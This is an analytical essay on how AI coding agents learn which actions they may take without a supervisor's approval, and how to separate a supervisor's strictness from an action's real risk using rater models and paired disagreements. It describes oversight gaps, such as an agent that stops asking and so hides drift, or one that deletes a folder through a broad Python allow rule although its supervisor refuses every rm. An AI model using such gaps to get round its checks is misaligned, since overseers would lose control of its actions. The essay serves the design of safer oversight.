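# Whose limits an AI agent learns when one supervisor decides what it may do alone

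## Permission decisions as judgements by one person

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. It can edit files, run commands, send messages and buy things. Some of these actions can do damage, so most agents have a permission check, which requires them to get a supervisor's approval before taking certain actions. The supervisor may be a person or another program. The actions the agent may take without asking make up its permitted autonomy. An agent can learn where that boundary lies from the supervisor's earlier answers, so that it needs to ask less often. But those answers reflect one supervisor's judgement, and another supervisor might allow different actions.

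Suppose a coding agent is tidying up a project and asks to delete a folder called `old-build` that nothing seems to use. Ruth, who supervises the agent on one team, once lost a week's work to a careless deletion and now refuses nearly all such requests, including this one. On another team, Colin gets the same request for a folder with the same contents and the same backup, and agrees within a second. After a few dozen similar requests, Ruth's agent has learned to leave folders alone and Colin's has learned to delete them without asking, a difference that nothing about the folder explains.

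Ruth and Colin are invented, but agents that learn this way exist. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in with a developer according to that developer's approvals, denials and corrections. It is meant to learn different policies for a cautious developer and a permissive one, which is its appeal for a developer working alone. The mistake is to treat the rule Ruth's agent learned as a fact about deleting folders rather than as her own judgement.

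### Allow, ask, block

A permission system can let a proposed action run, ask the supervisor about it, or stop it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has allow, ask and deny rules, while OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, lists allow, prompt and forbidden. When rules conflict, both products apply the more restrictive one. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule.

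*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) defines the problem formally. At each step, the system must produce one of the three outcomes based on the current action, the current policy and the user's past answers. It must never silently allow something the policy does not cover, but this requirement conflicts with the aim of interrupting the user as rarely as possible.

A system can decide whether to act alone by predicting whether its supervisor would approve. In *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026), the system compares the predicted probability of approval with two cut-offs. If these are 0.2 and 0.9, for example, it runs an action with a predicted probability of 0.95, blocks one at 0.05 and asks the supervisor about one at 0.6. The prediction can be very accurate about the supervisor's answer and still be a poor guide to what the action will do.

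Some systems have more than three outcomes. Hedwig can allow an action and flag it for later inspection, and others can first try an action in an isolated copy. Three outcomes are enough for working out whose limits an agent has learned. Of these, "ask" matters most because it is the only one that requires a new decision from the supervisor.

### What a supervisor's answer covers

The narrowest way to set a limit is an approval decision, a yes or no to one action in one context. Claude Code's prompt offers a plain "Yes", and often also a "Yes, and don't ask again". For a shell command, the second option saves a rule that lets matching commands in that repository (the project's store of files) run without a prompt. In an example from Anthropic, a user who looks at one run of the test suite can save a rule for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. Codex also saves a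 rule for future runs when a user adds a command to the allow list, and it may propose the rule itself. In both products, the saved rule covers a family of commands, although the supervisor has judged only one of them.

People also write standing rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose allow, ask or never for whole categories of consequence. Choosing "ask" means the person wants to look at each case before deciding, so counting it as a denial would be a mistake.

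The supervisor can also intervene halfway through a task, interrupting the agent to redirect or stop it. These interventions are hard to interpret, and so is a bare "no". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about permission requests, and they argue that tools should distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach. One interviewee, wary of deletions, preferred to carry out even justified ones by hand. A refusal like that means "leave this to me" rather than "this is dangerous". Claude Code lets the supervisor attach a comment to a denial and passes it to the agent as the reason, but a learner that stores only the "no" loses that reason.

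A "yes" has the same trouble. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from fatigue.

The supervisor can also be a program. In auto mode, described on Anthropic's *permission modes* page, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Like a human supervisor, the reviewing model may be strict or lax, and an update may change its standard.

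### An approval as a measurement

An approval decision depends on both the proposed action and the supervisor who judges it, and a single decision is not enough to separate the two influences. The same is true of one reading from a bathroom scale, which depends on both the person's weight and how the scale was set.

Ou describes an approval as a comparison between the action and the supervisor's own implicit threshold. Ruth may have refused because the deletion looked very dangerous, or because Ruth won't accept even a modest danger. Predicting Ruth's next answer doesn't require knowing which, and for that purpose Ou reasonably combines perceived danger and tolerance for danger in a single function. The distinction matters for conclusions about the folder or about a different supervisor.

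Medical examiners have known a version of this problem for at least a century. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, studied a clinical examination for British physicians in which two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark without conferring. If one of them regularly gives the lower mark, the candidates cannot be the reason. McManus and colleagues also explain why examiners' average marks don't reliably show who is stricter: examiners see different candidates, and some test stations are harder than others. Supervisors' refusal rates have the same weakness, since Ruth may refuse more than Colin because her agent works with the customer database.

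So an approval can be treated as an examiner's mark, with the action as the candidate. I̶t̶ is not a perfect fit.

Unlike an examiner, who judges a completed performance, a supervisor judges an action before the agent takes it, often from one line of text. An examination board can also assign two examiners to every station, whereas an agent usually has one supervisor.

The training of doctors offers a closer parallel. Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues (2017), in *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, examine how a supervising physician decides how much a trainee may do alone. A student might take a history unobserved from a 29-year-old with a cough, but need closer supervision with a 49-year-old who also has chest pain. In their framework, the decision depends on the trainee, the task and the circumstances, and also on the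 physician's own propensity to trust, which they describe as something like a personality trait. Circumstances can outweigh the other factors. A physician may give an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because nobody else is available, and anyone who saw only the decision would mistake it for confidence in the trainee.

### Severity, drift, blind spots and plain error

Severity is a supervisor's general tendency to deny what other supervisors would approve. For example, a severe parent might refuse the late film, the sleepover and the bus into town when the neighbours allow their children all three. Examiners call their strict colleagues hawks and the lenient ones doves, though McManus and colleagues stress that these are the ends of a continuum. Severity is comparative, so it can't be measured without other supervisors to compare against. It isn't necessarily a fault, since a medical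 examiner who fails many candidates may be protecting patients.

Drift is a change over time in the standard a supervisor applies to the same actions. Parents who rang the babysitter every hour in January but no longer ring in June have drifted, provided the babysitter is no better and the children are no easier to look after. Ou expects supervisors to start a project cautiously and loosen up as they come to trust familiar patterns, with occasional abrupt shifts, such as when they move to a new codebase. Approving more actions isn't necessarily drift if the actions have become safer. If Ruth's team sets up nightly backups in March and she approves more deletions in April, her standard may not have changed, because the backups make deletions safer.

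A blind spot is a kind of dangerous action that a supervisor regularly approves because they don't notice the danger. Even strict supervisors can have them. Ruth refuses any command that begins with `rm`, which is the usual way to delete files, but she approves `find` commands because she knows `find` as a way to search for files. However, `find build -type f -delete` deletes every file it finds in the folder `build`. If Ruth had known this and approved the command anyway, her approval would reflect tolerance rather than a blind spot.

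Random error is different from all of these. For example, Ruth might misread a path when the phone rings and approve a deletion she would have refused a minute earlier. *Exploration of a possible relationship between examiner stringency and personality factors* similarly distinguishes an examiner's consistent tendency to mark high or low from a more random source of disagreement. Slips have no consistent direction, so over many decisions they add more noise than bias to what the agent learns. Severity does not average out in this way, so after a thousand of Ruth's decisions the agent has a more precise record of a strict person's judgements.

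*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way measurement theory splits a test score into an overall average, separate parts for the person tested, the test item and the rater, further parts for their combinations, and a residual. Approvals can be split the same way, with the supervisor as the rater. Severity then belongs in the supervisor's part, a blind spot peculiar to Ruth belongs in the combination of Ruth with that kind of action, and random error belongs in the residual. Because supervisors can drift, the supervisor's part needs a date.

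If Ruth has judged only one `find … -delete` command, nobody can tell whether her approval was a slip or the first sign of a blind spot. A blind spot that every supervisor shares creates no difference between their judgements, so it ends up in the action's own part and makes the action look safe.

### Probability, odds and the logit

Separating these influences means adding and subtracting them, which is easier with logits than with probabilities. Suppose Colin approves 80 out of 100 requests like the folder deletion. His probability of approval, *p*, is 0.8. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four approvals for every denial. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 4, which is about 1.39. If Ruth approves 20 out of 100 such requests, her odds are 0.25 and her logit is about −1.39.

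| Probability of approval | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |

A logit of zero means an even chance, and the scale has no limit in either direction, so a fixed amount of strictness can be subtracted from any starting point without producing an impossible probability. If a supervisor is exactly one logit stricter than Colin, an action that Colin approves half the time gets that supervisor's approval about 27% of the time, and one that Colin approves 95% of the time gets it about 87% of the time. The same difference in strictness lowers approval by 23 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second. Anyone comparing raw approval rates would conclude that the two supervisors nearly agree about safe actions but disagree about doubtful ones. For this reason, rater models, the statistical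 models that split a judgement into a part due to the thing judged and a part due to the judge, add the parts on the logit scale.

### Task risk and estimated risk

Task risk is the probability and size of the harm an action would do in its context, whatever anyone thinks of it. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a system that decides how much scrutiny each of an agent's actions should get, multiplies the probability that the action is wrong by the consequence if it is, rated from 0 to 1. If there is a 2% chance that someone still needs the old folder, and losing it would rate 0.5, the expected harm is 0.01. With a good backup, the loss might rate only 0.05, which would reduce the expected harm to 0.001 even though a mistake is just as likely.

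Nobody can look up these true values at the moment of decision, so Zhang and colleagues use one set of symbols for them and another for the estimates that the running system has to rely on.

For learned permissions, estimated risk is the position a rater model gives an action based on supervisors' yes-or-no decisions. Even after the model has fully adjusted for Ruth's severity and Colin's leniency, the estimate still reflects what supervisors think of the action. A disposable test folder named `production` will get a high estimated risk although its task risk is very low. A `find` command with `-delete` will get a low estimated risk despite its high task risk if no supervisor knows what `-delete` does, and asking ten more supervisors who don't know either will only make the wrong estimate look more certain. Estimated risk can be treated as task risk only where somebody has checked it against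 outcomes, such as whether files were lost, restored or never missed.

Whoever sets up a learning agent therefore has to ask how much of a learned limit comes from the action itself and how much from the person supervising it. "Ask before deleting folders" might be sound advice for any team, or it might reflect the week of work Ruth once lost. The agent can't tell which from its record of Ruth's decisions alone.

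An agent may also keep the limits it learned from one supervisor after another takes over. If Colin takes over Ruth's agent, it will keep asking about deletions or refusing them, and Colin will notice and complain. Ruth may not notice a problem if she takes over Colin's agent, because it has learned not to ask about deletions and so never gives her the chance to refuse them, as she would have.

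## How an agent learns limits from one supervisor

To learn Ruth's limits, an agent has to decide which of her earlier answers bear on a new request, and how strongly. It could keep a tally and stop proposing folder deletions if she has refused nine out of ten. But requests rarely repeat exactly, and a tally for `old-build` doesn't help when the agent wants to delete `old-dist`. Ou works out a full solution for a policy gateway, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out.

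### From yes and no to a prediction

The gateway describes a request by its action (the tool, its arguments and the resource it would touch) and its context (the state of the repository, the task and the session so far). Ou writes the two together as *x* and assumes that a hidden function *f* gives each request a number, which is higher the more acceptable this supervisor finds it. The probability of approval is then

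Pr(approve | *x*) = Φ(*f*(*x*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A value of 0 means an even chance. Ruth's 20% approval rate for folder deletions corresponds to an *f* of about −0.84, and Colin's 80% to about 0.84. Statisticians call this a probit link. It does the same job as the logit with a slightly different curve, and in practice the two rarely lead to different conclusions.

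Nobody can observe *f* directly, so the gateway infers it from Ruth's yes-or-no answers with a Gaussian process, which describes uncertainty about a whole function. For each request, the process gives a best estimate of *f* and a spread around that estimate. It also links the estimates for similar requests, so when Ruth refuses one deletion, the estimate falls for that request and, by a smaller amount, for similar ones.

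How much a past decision counts depends on how similar the earlier request is to the new one. Ou calculates this by multiplying three scores, for the similarity of the two requests' actions, contexts and times. Suppose Ruth has just refused to delete `old-build` and the agent now wants to delete `old-dist`. If the actions score 0.9, the contexts 0.8 and the times 1, the overall similarity is 0.72, and her refusal counts heavily. In an unrelated repository, the context might score only 0.1, so the overall similarity would be 0.09 and her refusal would hardly matter. In Ou's own examples, approving a file write in the source folder counts in favour of writes in the test folder, and refusing a database command that contains `DROP`, which removes a table, counts against `TRUNCATE`, which empties one. For a tool with no history, the gateway uses a starting guess, which Ou sets so that the gateway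 asks.

The time similarity is exp(−|*t* − *t*′|/λ), where *t* and *t*′ are the positions of the two requests in the sequence and λ sets how quickly the gateway discounts older answers. With λ at 200 decisions, an answer from 200 decisions ago has a time similarity of 0.37, and one from 600 decisions ago 0.05. Ou includes this term because supervisors' standards change over time. The term is crude because it discounts old answers at the same rate whether or not the supervisor's standard has changed.

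Finally, the gateway turns its guess into a predicted probability of approval, which is approximately Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ is the best guess for *f* and σ is the spread. Suppose two requested actions both have a μ of 1.5. If σ is 0.3 for the first and 2 for the second, the predictions are 0.92 and 0.75. With an upper cut-off of 0.9, the gateway runs the first action and asks about the second. A request can land in the "ask" region because the gateway has too little evidence, in which case an answer will help, or because the supervisor is undecided, in which case another answer will change little.

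Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built, uses a simpler method. It adds up 13 weighted features of a proposed change on the logit scale, including its size, how much of the system it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes. It adjusts the weights after every decision. The initial weights come from synthetic examples that encode the designers' own view of risk, so a new user starts with the designers' limits. Some of those limits never go away. Shukla and colleagues trained one copy on the decisions of an invented cautious developer and another on those of an invented permissive one, then gave both the same 11 write operations. The cautious developer's copy checked in six times. The permissive developer's copy checked in four times, although a judge model given that developer's rules rated none of the check-ins necessary. Those four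 were deliberate, because Hedwig keeps some checks on first-time file reads and on changes to a program's public interface even for developers who trust it.

### Agreement with a simulated supervisor

No public dataset follows one supervisor's approvals through a project, so Ou tested the gateway on a simulated supervisor. The simulated agent had 18 tools, whose effects varied in how reversible, sensitive and far-reaching they were. It used them in seven kinds of task, on resources of eight sensitivity levels. The supervisor's tolerance depended on these properties and on trust, which built up over time and dropped abruptly at decision 750. While trust was low, the supervisor also vetoed irreversible actions on sensitive resources. The gateway received the properties of each action but had to infer the trust and the veto from the supervisor's answers.

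Ou ran 1,500 decisions six times with different random seeds. The first 560 decisions of each run were for learning. Over the next 490, the gateway decided 68% of actions without asking, with 97.3% accuracy and a false-allow rate of 2.4%. A false allow is an action the gateway ran in violation of the supervisor's standard. Ou also tuned the cut-offs on these 490 decisions, which would normally make the results look better than they would on new decisions. But accuracy was higher on the last 450 decisions, when the cut-offs were frozen. The gateway decided 64% of those without asking, with 99.7% accuracy and a false-allow rate of 0.3%.

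The gateway's accuracy came mostly from using similarities between tools. For comparison, Ou ran a learner that treated every tool separately, which got only 69% of the same 490 decisions right. Its false-allow rate was about the same as the gateway's, so most of its errors must have been needless blocks. On one kind of file write that neither had ever asked the supervisor about, the gateway was right 98.7% of the time and the simpler learner 66.7%. However, the gateway still asked the supervisor about roughly a third of requests, more than twice Ou's target of 10–15%.

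All of these accuracies measure agreement with the simulated supervisor. No files are lost in the simulation, and the outcome of a decision doesn't affect its score. If the simulated supervisor had approved every `find … -delete` command, the gateway would have learned to run them all and scored perfectly on those commands.

The gateway's ability to generalise makes this worse. Suppose Ruth approves two `find` commands that end in `-delete`, both in the `build` folder, without noticing what they do. A tally would confine her mistake to those two commands. The gateway raises its estimate for the next such command because the tool is the same and the arguments are similar, but that command may run in the source code folder. Generalising saves Ruth from having to refuse `DROP` and `TRUNCATE` separately, but it also extends her mistake to commands she has never seen.

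A well-chosen measure of similarity could limit the damage. Ou suggests that two actions might count as similar when they are equally reversible. Under that rule, `find … -delete` would resemble `rm`, Ruth's many refusals of `rm` would lower the estimate, and the gateway might well ask her. But this works only if whoever set up the gateway had marked `-delete` as irreversible, so somebody else must already have noticed the danger that Ruth missed.

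### Why settled questions stay settled

The gateway did not learn faster when it asked the supervisor about requests it was uncertain about, although Ou expected it to. With the same number of questions, it placed 76.5% of decisions on the correct side of the boundary between allowing and blocking when it asked about uncertain requests, and 78.4% when it asked at random. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so it doesn't establish that random asking is better. But targeted questions did no better even when the supervisor's standard never changed (80.6%, against 83.9% for random questions).

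Ou's explanation is that once the gateway becomes confident about a kind of action, it stops asking about it, so it never updates its estimate and misses any change in the supervisor's tolerance. Random questions occasionally cover these kinds of action. The time-decay term gives old evidence less weight, but it does not by itself produce new questions. Ou proposes a rule that also accounts for the time since the gateway last asked, and leaves it for future work.

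This is why Colin's agent would not ask Ruth about folder deletions if she took it over. Without those questions, it is also harder to test for drift, because a test needs fresh answers to old questions.

### A proof that the learner converges

Robotics researchers had a formal model of this kind of learning several years earlier. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a robot that chooses a level of autonomy along with each action. There are four levels, from lowest to highest: a person does the job, the robot asks for approval before acting, the robot acts while a person watches and can override it, and the robot acts with nobody involved. The robot learns how likely the person is to approve, disapprove or override in each situation, and picks the level with the lowest expected cost, which includes the person's time.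 It must get the person's permission before trying a level that is currently off limits, a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

Such a robot will provably end up at the best level of autonomy for every action in every situation. In a simulated delivery task on a campus, the robot asked for approval before 46% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it had stopped asking for approval. It did 87.5% of its actions alone and handed the rest to a person.

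Basich and colleagues define the "best" level as the one with the lowest cost given how this particular person responds. They say the system is only as competent as that person believes it to be. Their proof therefore guarantees convergence to a robot that suits its supervisor, whether that is Ruth or Colin.

The proof also assumes that the person nearly always responds the same way when given the same request twice with no new information. Their standard must be fixed or eventually settle. The robot must be able to reach the best level by passing only through levels the person is willing to allow. It must also keep encountering every combination of situation and action, a condition that fails when an agent stops asking. In the delivery task, the robot settled on a route and no longer visited most of the campus, and its choice of level stayed wrong in about a tenth of all situations.

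Even consistent feedback can look erratic to a learner. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues note that their convergence result doesn't establish how good the final level is. They give the example of a robot that has received 50% approvals and 50% disapprovals for opening a closed door. Once it takes the door's size into account, it finds that the person always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones. Similarly, Ruth might refuse deletions only on Friday afternoons, when nobody will be around to restore a backup. If her agent doesn't record the day, it will mistake her sensible rule for random error. Basich and colleagues' method looks for situations where feedback seems random, then searches the unused sensor data for a feature that explains it. In their simulations this worked well when the robot travelled widely. When it repeated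 a single route, it crossed only one crosswalk and never discovered that visibility at crosswalks mattered.

Different people may also respond to different features of a situation. In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) studied when two safety drivers overrode a prototype self-driving car by braking or accelerating. One feature correlated at 0.29 with a certain type of override by the first driver, and at −0.04 with the same type by the second. They conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone. That seems right, though some of the difference may be due to traffic if the two drivers didn't face the same conditions.

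### Borrowing from other people's decisions

Learning from one person is slow at first, and an obvious shortcut is to use other people's decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* with 205 participants, who imagined training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant might pass to a tool, such as a passport number for a travel booking, participants chose always share, share once, refuse once or never share. The researchers then tried to predict the "always" and "never" answers.

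The full model combines two methods. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, finds people with similar records and uses their answers to fill the gaps in one person's record. A language model then makes the prediction from the higher-confidence filled-in answers, the person's own history, and some background, such as age range and attitude to privacy.

The model was right 66.9% of the time when it had none of the person's own decisions to go on. A program that always predicted "share" would have been right 69% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the dataset were "always share", but it would have given away everything people wanted to keep back. A history of one to four queries, each of which could involve several pieces of data, raised the model's accuracy to 77.7%, and the full history raised it to 85.1%. Borrowed answers added only 0.7 points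 once the person had a history, since the language model reached 84.4% without them.

The model's accuracy varied widely between participants, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. Some of that gap must be luck, because Wu and colleagues grouped participants by the same accuracy scores they then compared. But the worst-predicted participants also had shorter histories, and their choices tended to vary more from one area of life to another. One participant readily shared data about travel, health and the home but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life. The model predicted that person's choices with 49.0% accuracy, no better than a coin toss.

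The borrowed answers were right 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted group and 89.5% for the worst, and the model still tended to follow them when they were wrong. For an unusual supervisor, this is the more worrying finding. If most developers approve folder deletions, an agent that borrows answers will probably start by expecting Ruth to approve them too, and it may delete a folder on her behalf because Colin and people like him would have approved.

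Borrowing from other people's records pulls Ruth's agent towards the average. That may give a better policy if she is stricter than she needs to be, and a worse one if her project is riskier than most. The blended prediction doesn't show which is the case, and Ruth would have trouble finding out how much of the limit came from her own record.

An agent that borrows from other people's decisions can pick up their shared mistakes along with their good judgment. Participants often agreed to share data that the task didn't need. When they mistakenly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Arguably, a person's own preference should decide how their data is used. A shared production database is different because the people a deletion would harm aren't the ones answering the prompt.

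### What real approval records contain

In Ou's simulation, the supervisor considered every request. By contrast, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A program that always predicted "yes" would be right 97% of the time without learning anything about anyone's limits, so high accuracy on such records is not evidence that an agent has learned those limits.

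The agent learns slowly from so few denials. At that rate, 1,000 prompts produce about 30, spread over every kind of action it attempts. The information one answer gives about a supervisor's position on the logit scale is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of approval. That is 0.25 for an evenly balanced request and 0.029 for one with a 97% chance of approval, so the agent needs eight or nine routine prompts to learn as much as it would from one evenly balanced one. If Colin approves 97% of some kind of request, a colleague who is one logit stricter will approve about 92%. Over 100 prompts each, Colin would deny roughly three and the colleague eight, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

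Unbroken approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. A supervisor who would deny 14% of a certain kind of command still has about a one in twenty chance of approving the first 20. An agent that took those 20 approvals as permission to stop asking would never see the denials that would have come later.

Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and even an attentive supervisor would approve nearly all of those. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless, but other evidence suggests that many aren't reading closely. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a loss of attention that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto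 mode* calls "approval fatigue". These answers are self-reported, so the true figures may be worse. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a planted dangerous command.

An agent can learn more from some approvals than from others. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. An approved deletion is therefore probably better evidence of the supervisor's judgement than an approved file read, but a record of only approvals and refusals counts them equally. In testing Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues had it infer that a developer wanted fewer check-ins if the developer had approved at least 90% of requests. The average Claude Code user would easily meet that threshold, whether or not they had been reading the prompts.

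Users reject plans more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be so, but rejecting a plan is also the natural way to ask for a different one. A developer who wanted the tests written first will reject a safe plan. Plan rejections are plentiful and good evidence of what the developer wants done, but an agent that treats them as judgements of danger will mostly learn the developer's preferences.

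Standing rules keep many decisions out of the record. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing some kind of shell command. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which is nearly as broad because it lets the agent run any Python program. (Anthropic doesn't say clearly whether these two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule.) At some point, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

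Suppose Ruth, who refuses every `rm`, has a rule that automatically allows Python because she got tired of approving test scripts. Her agent can now delete `old-build` with one line of Python without prompting her, while the record still shows that she refuses deletions. If the learner also counts each action that ran under the rule as an approval, one click becomes hundreds of apparent approvals of whatever the Python programs did. A learner should at least store whether each answer came from a person looking at the request or from a rule.

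Ruth can at least find and delete a standing rule, whereas a limit that a Gaussian process has inferred from 300 answers isn't written down in any one place. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that most commercial agents let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given, but few of the research systems do. Hedwig, one of the exceptions, lets a developer inspect its thresholds and withdraw a learned permission for one area of the code without erasing the rest.

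## Collecting decisions that separate strictness from risk

Ruth's answers alone can't show whether she is strict or her agent's actions are dangerous, and the simplest rater model shows exactly why. In this model,

logit *P*(approve) = θ − β − λ,

where θ is the competence the agent has demonstrated, β is the action's risk as supervisors see it, and λ is the supervisor's severity. Approval becomes more likely with a more capable agent, a safer action or a more lenient supervisor.

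### What one supervisor's record leaves open

Suppose Ruth approves 20% of her agent's folder deletions and 95% of its test runs, which are logits of −1.39 and 2.94. Set θ to zero for the moment. If Ruth's severity is 0, the two risks must be 1.39 and −2.94. If her severity is 2, they must be −0.61 and −4.94. Both versions predict exactly the same approval rates. The same goes for any constant *c* that someone adds to λ and subtracts from every β, because

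θ − (β − *c*) − (λ + *c*) = θ − β − λ.

A million more of Ruth's decisions would pin down the two approval rates very precisely and still not favour one version over the other.

In every version, deleting a folder still comes out 4.33 logits riskier than running the tests, so Ruth's record is enough to rank actions by risk and estimate the gaps between them. This assumes that she is equally strict about every kind of action, which is doubtful because she once lost a week's work to a deletion.

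Competence has the same problem, since adding a constant to θ and to every β also changes nothing. With a single version of the agent, θ can stay at zero. But if Ruth's team has a newer version than Colin's, some of his apparent strictness or leniency may be a difference between the agents. Comparing the two supervisors fairly therefore requires the same agent as well as the same actions.

### The gap between two supervisors

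Overlap, in which two or more supervisors judge the same actions independently, separates strictness from risk. If Colin judges the same deletions by the same agent and approves 80% of them, the difference of about 2.8 between the two supervisors' logits can only come from severity, because θ and β are the same for both.

Disagreements give a more direct estimate. For any one action, let *a* be the probability that Ruth approves it and *b* the probability that Colin does. If neither knows the other's answer, the chance that Ruth denies and Colin approves is (1 − *a*)*b*, and the chance of the reverse is *a*(1 − *b*). The first divided by the second is Colin's odds of approval divided by Ruth's:

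[*b*/(1 − *b*)] / [*a*/(1 − *a*)] = exp(θ − β − λ(Colin)) / exp(θ − β − λ(Ruth)) = exp(λ(Ruth) − λ(Colin)).

Both θ and β have cancelled. The ratio is the same for a harmless action and a terrible one, so it is legitimate to add up the disagreements over all the shared requests and take the logarithm:

λ(Ruth) − λ(Colin) ≈ ln(Ruth denies and Colin approves / Colin denies and Ruth approves).

Hanson's lecture notes, *Analysis of matched pairs*, derive the same formula for people who answer one question twice. The standard error is the square root of 1/*n* + 1/*m*, where *n* and *m* are the two counts of disagreements.

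Say Ruth and Colin both judge 300 requests of all kinds. Ruth alone denies 30 of them and Colin alone denies 12. The estimated gap in strictness is ln(30/12) = 0.92 logits, with a standard error of √(1/30 + 1/12) = 0.34. The 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.59, so Ruth is very probably stricter, but the difference could be small or large.

The 258 requests on which they agreed don't enter the calculation. In Hanson's example, pollsters asked 1,600 British voters twice, six months apart, whether they approved of the prime minister. The estimate of how opinion moved uses only the 236 who switched their answer.

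Comparing overall refusal rates on the shared requests would include the agreements, but it understates the gap. If Ruth and Colin both denied another 20 of the 300, Ruth denied 50 in total and Colin 32, and the logits of those rates differ by only 0.52. Averaging over easy and hard requests makes the difference look smaller than it is on each request.

The estimate of 0.92 is also much smaller than the 2.8 for folder deletions, although the model implies that the two should be equal. Suppose folder deletions make up 20 of the 300 requests, and account for 13 of Ruth's 30 lone denials and one of Colin's 12. The gap on the other requests is then ln(17/11) = 0.44, with a standard error of 0.39, so Ruth may be no stricter than Colin on those. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found a similar pattern among human reviewers of an AI interviewer. The gap between two of the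 reviewers was large on some parts of the scoring form and close to zero on others. A single figure for Ruth's severity is therefore an average over the requests in the sample, and the gap is worth estimating separately for any kind of action with enough disagreements.

### Getting enough disagreements

Each disagreement contains exactly one denial, so 42 disagreements in 600 answers are possible only if at least 7% of the answers are denials. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users denied 3% of prompts.

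The shortfall is worse than those percentages suggest, because denials tend to cluster. Suppose that 6% of requests are borderline, that Colin approves half of those, and that everybody approves the rest, so Colin's overall denial rate is 3%. Among 300 shared requests, 18 are borderline. A colleague who is one logit stricter would deny about seven that Colin approves, and Colin would deny two or three that the colleague approves. The estimated gap between them would have a standard error of about 0.75 logits, nearly as large as the gap. With 84 borderline requests, they would disagree on about 42, as many as in the example above. But finding those 84 in ordinary traffic would require second opinions on about 1,400 requests, and nearly all of them would waste Colin's time.

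The sample should contain a much larger share of borderline requests than ordinary traffic does. An agent that already predicts approval can select requests whose predicted probability of approval is between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. A new agent has no predictions, but whoever sets it up can start with actions that are hard to reverse or that touch shared data. Choosing requests by their risk doesn't bias the paired estimate, because the risk cancels out within each pair.

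Two supervisors' strictness can't be compared if the requests they both judge are chosen by the first supervisor's answer. If a team sends Colin only the requests that Ruth has denied, he can never deny one she approved. The count of such cases is zero by design, which makes Ruth look infinitely strict. Many organisations already have an appeals process that works this way. Its records show two supervisors judging the same requests, but they can't be used to measure strictness.

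The sample should keep some routine requests, because a dangerous action can look routine and because a long run of hard cases may change how people judge. The log should record each request's probability of selection. If the team samples half of the borderline requests and 2% of the routine ones, each sampled borderline request represents two such requests, and each sampled routine request represents 50. The paired estimate doesn't need these weights, but any estimate of how often a supervisor refuses requests in ordinary work does.

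### Making the answers comparable

Collection should start by logging the context of each request: the exact action, the state of the files it would touch, whether a backup exists, the agent's version, what the prompt displayed, and whether a person or a saved rule answered. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that people often decide based on "intangibles" that nobody records. Suppose Ruth refuses a deletion because a customer demonstration starts in ten minutes. If the log omits this, Colin will judge a safer request than the one Ruth saw, and the difference in their answers will look like strictness on Ruth's part. A one-line reason from the supervisor would prevent this, but asking for one every time would make the prompts even more tiresome, so it may be enough to ask on the sampled requests.

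The second judge must not see the first answer or learn whether the action went ahead, because the derivation multiplies two probabilities as if the answers were independent once the action is fixed. The damage from breaking this rule depends on how the second judge defers to the first. If Colin copies half of Ruth's answers, both counts halve, to 15 and 6, and the estimate stays at 0.92 while its standard error rises to 0.48. But people may well defer more readily to a refusal, because it feels like the safe choice. If Colin goes along with half of Ruth's refusals and none of her approvals, the counts become 15 and 12, and the estimated gap falls to 0.22.

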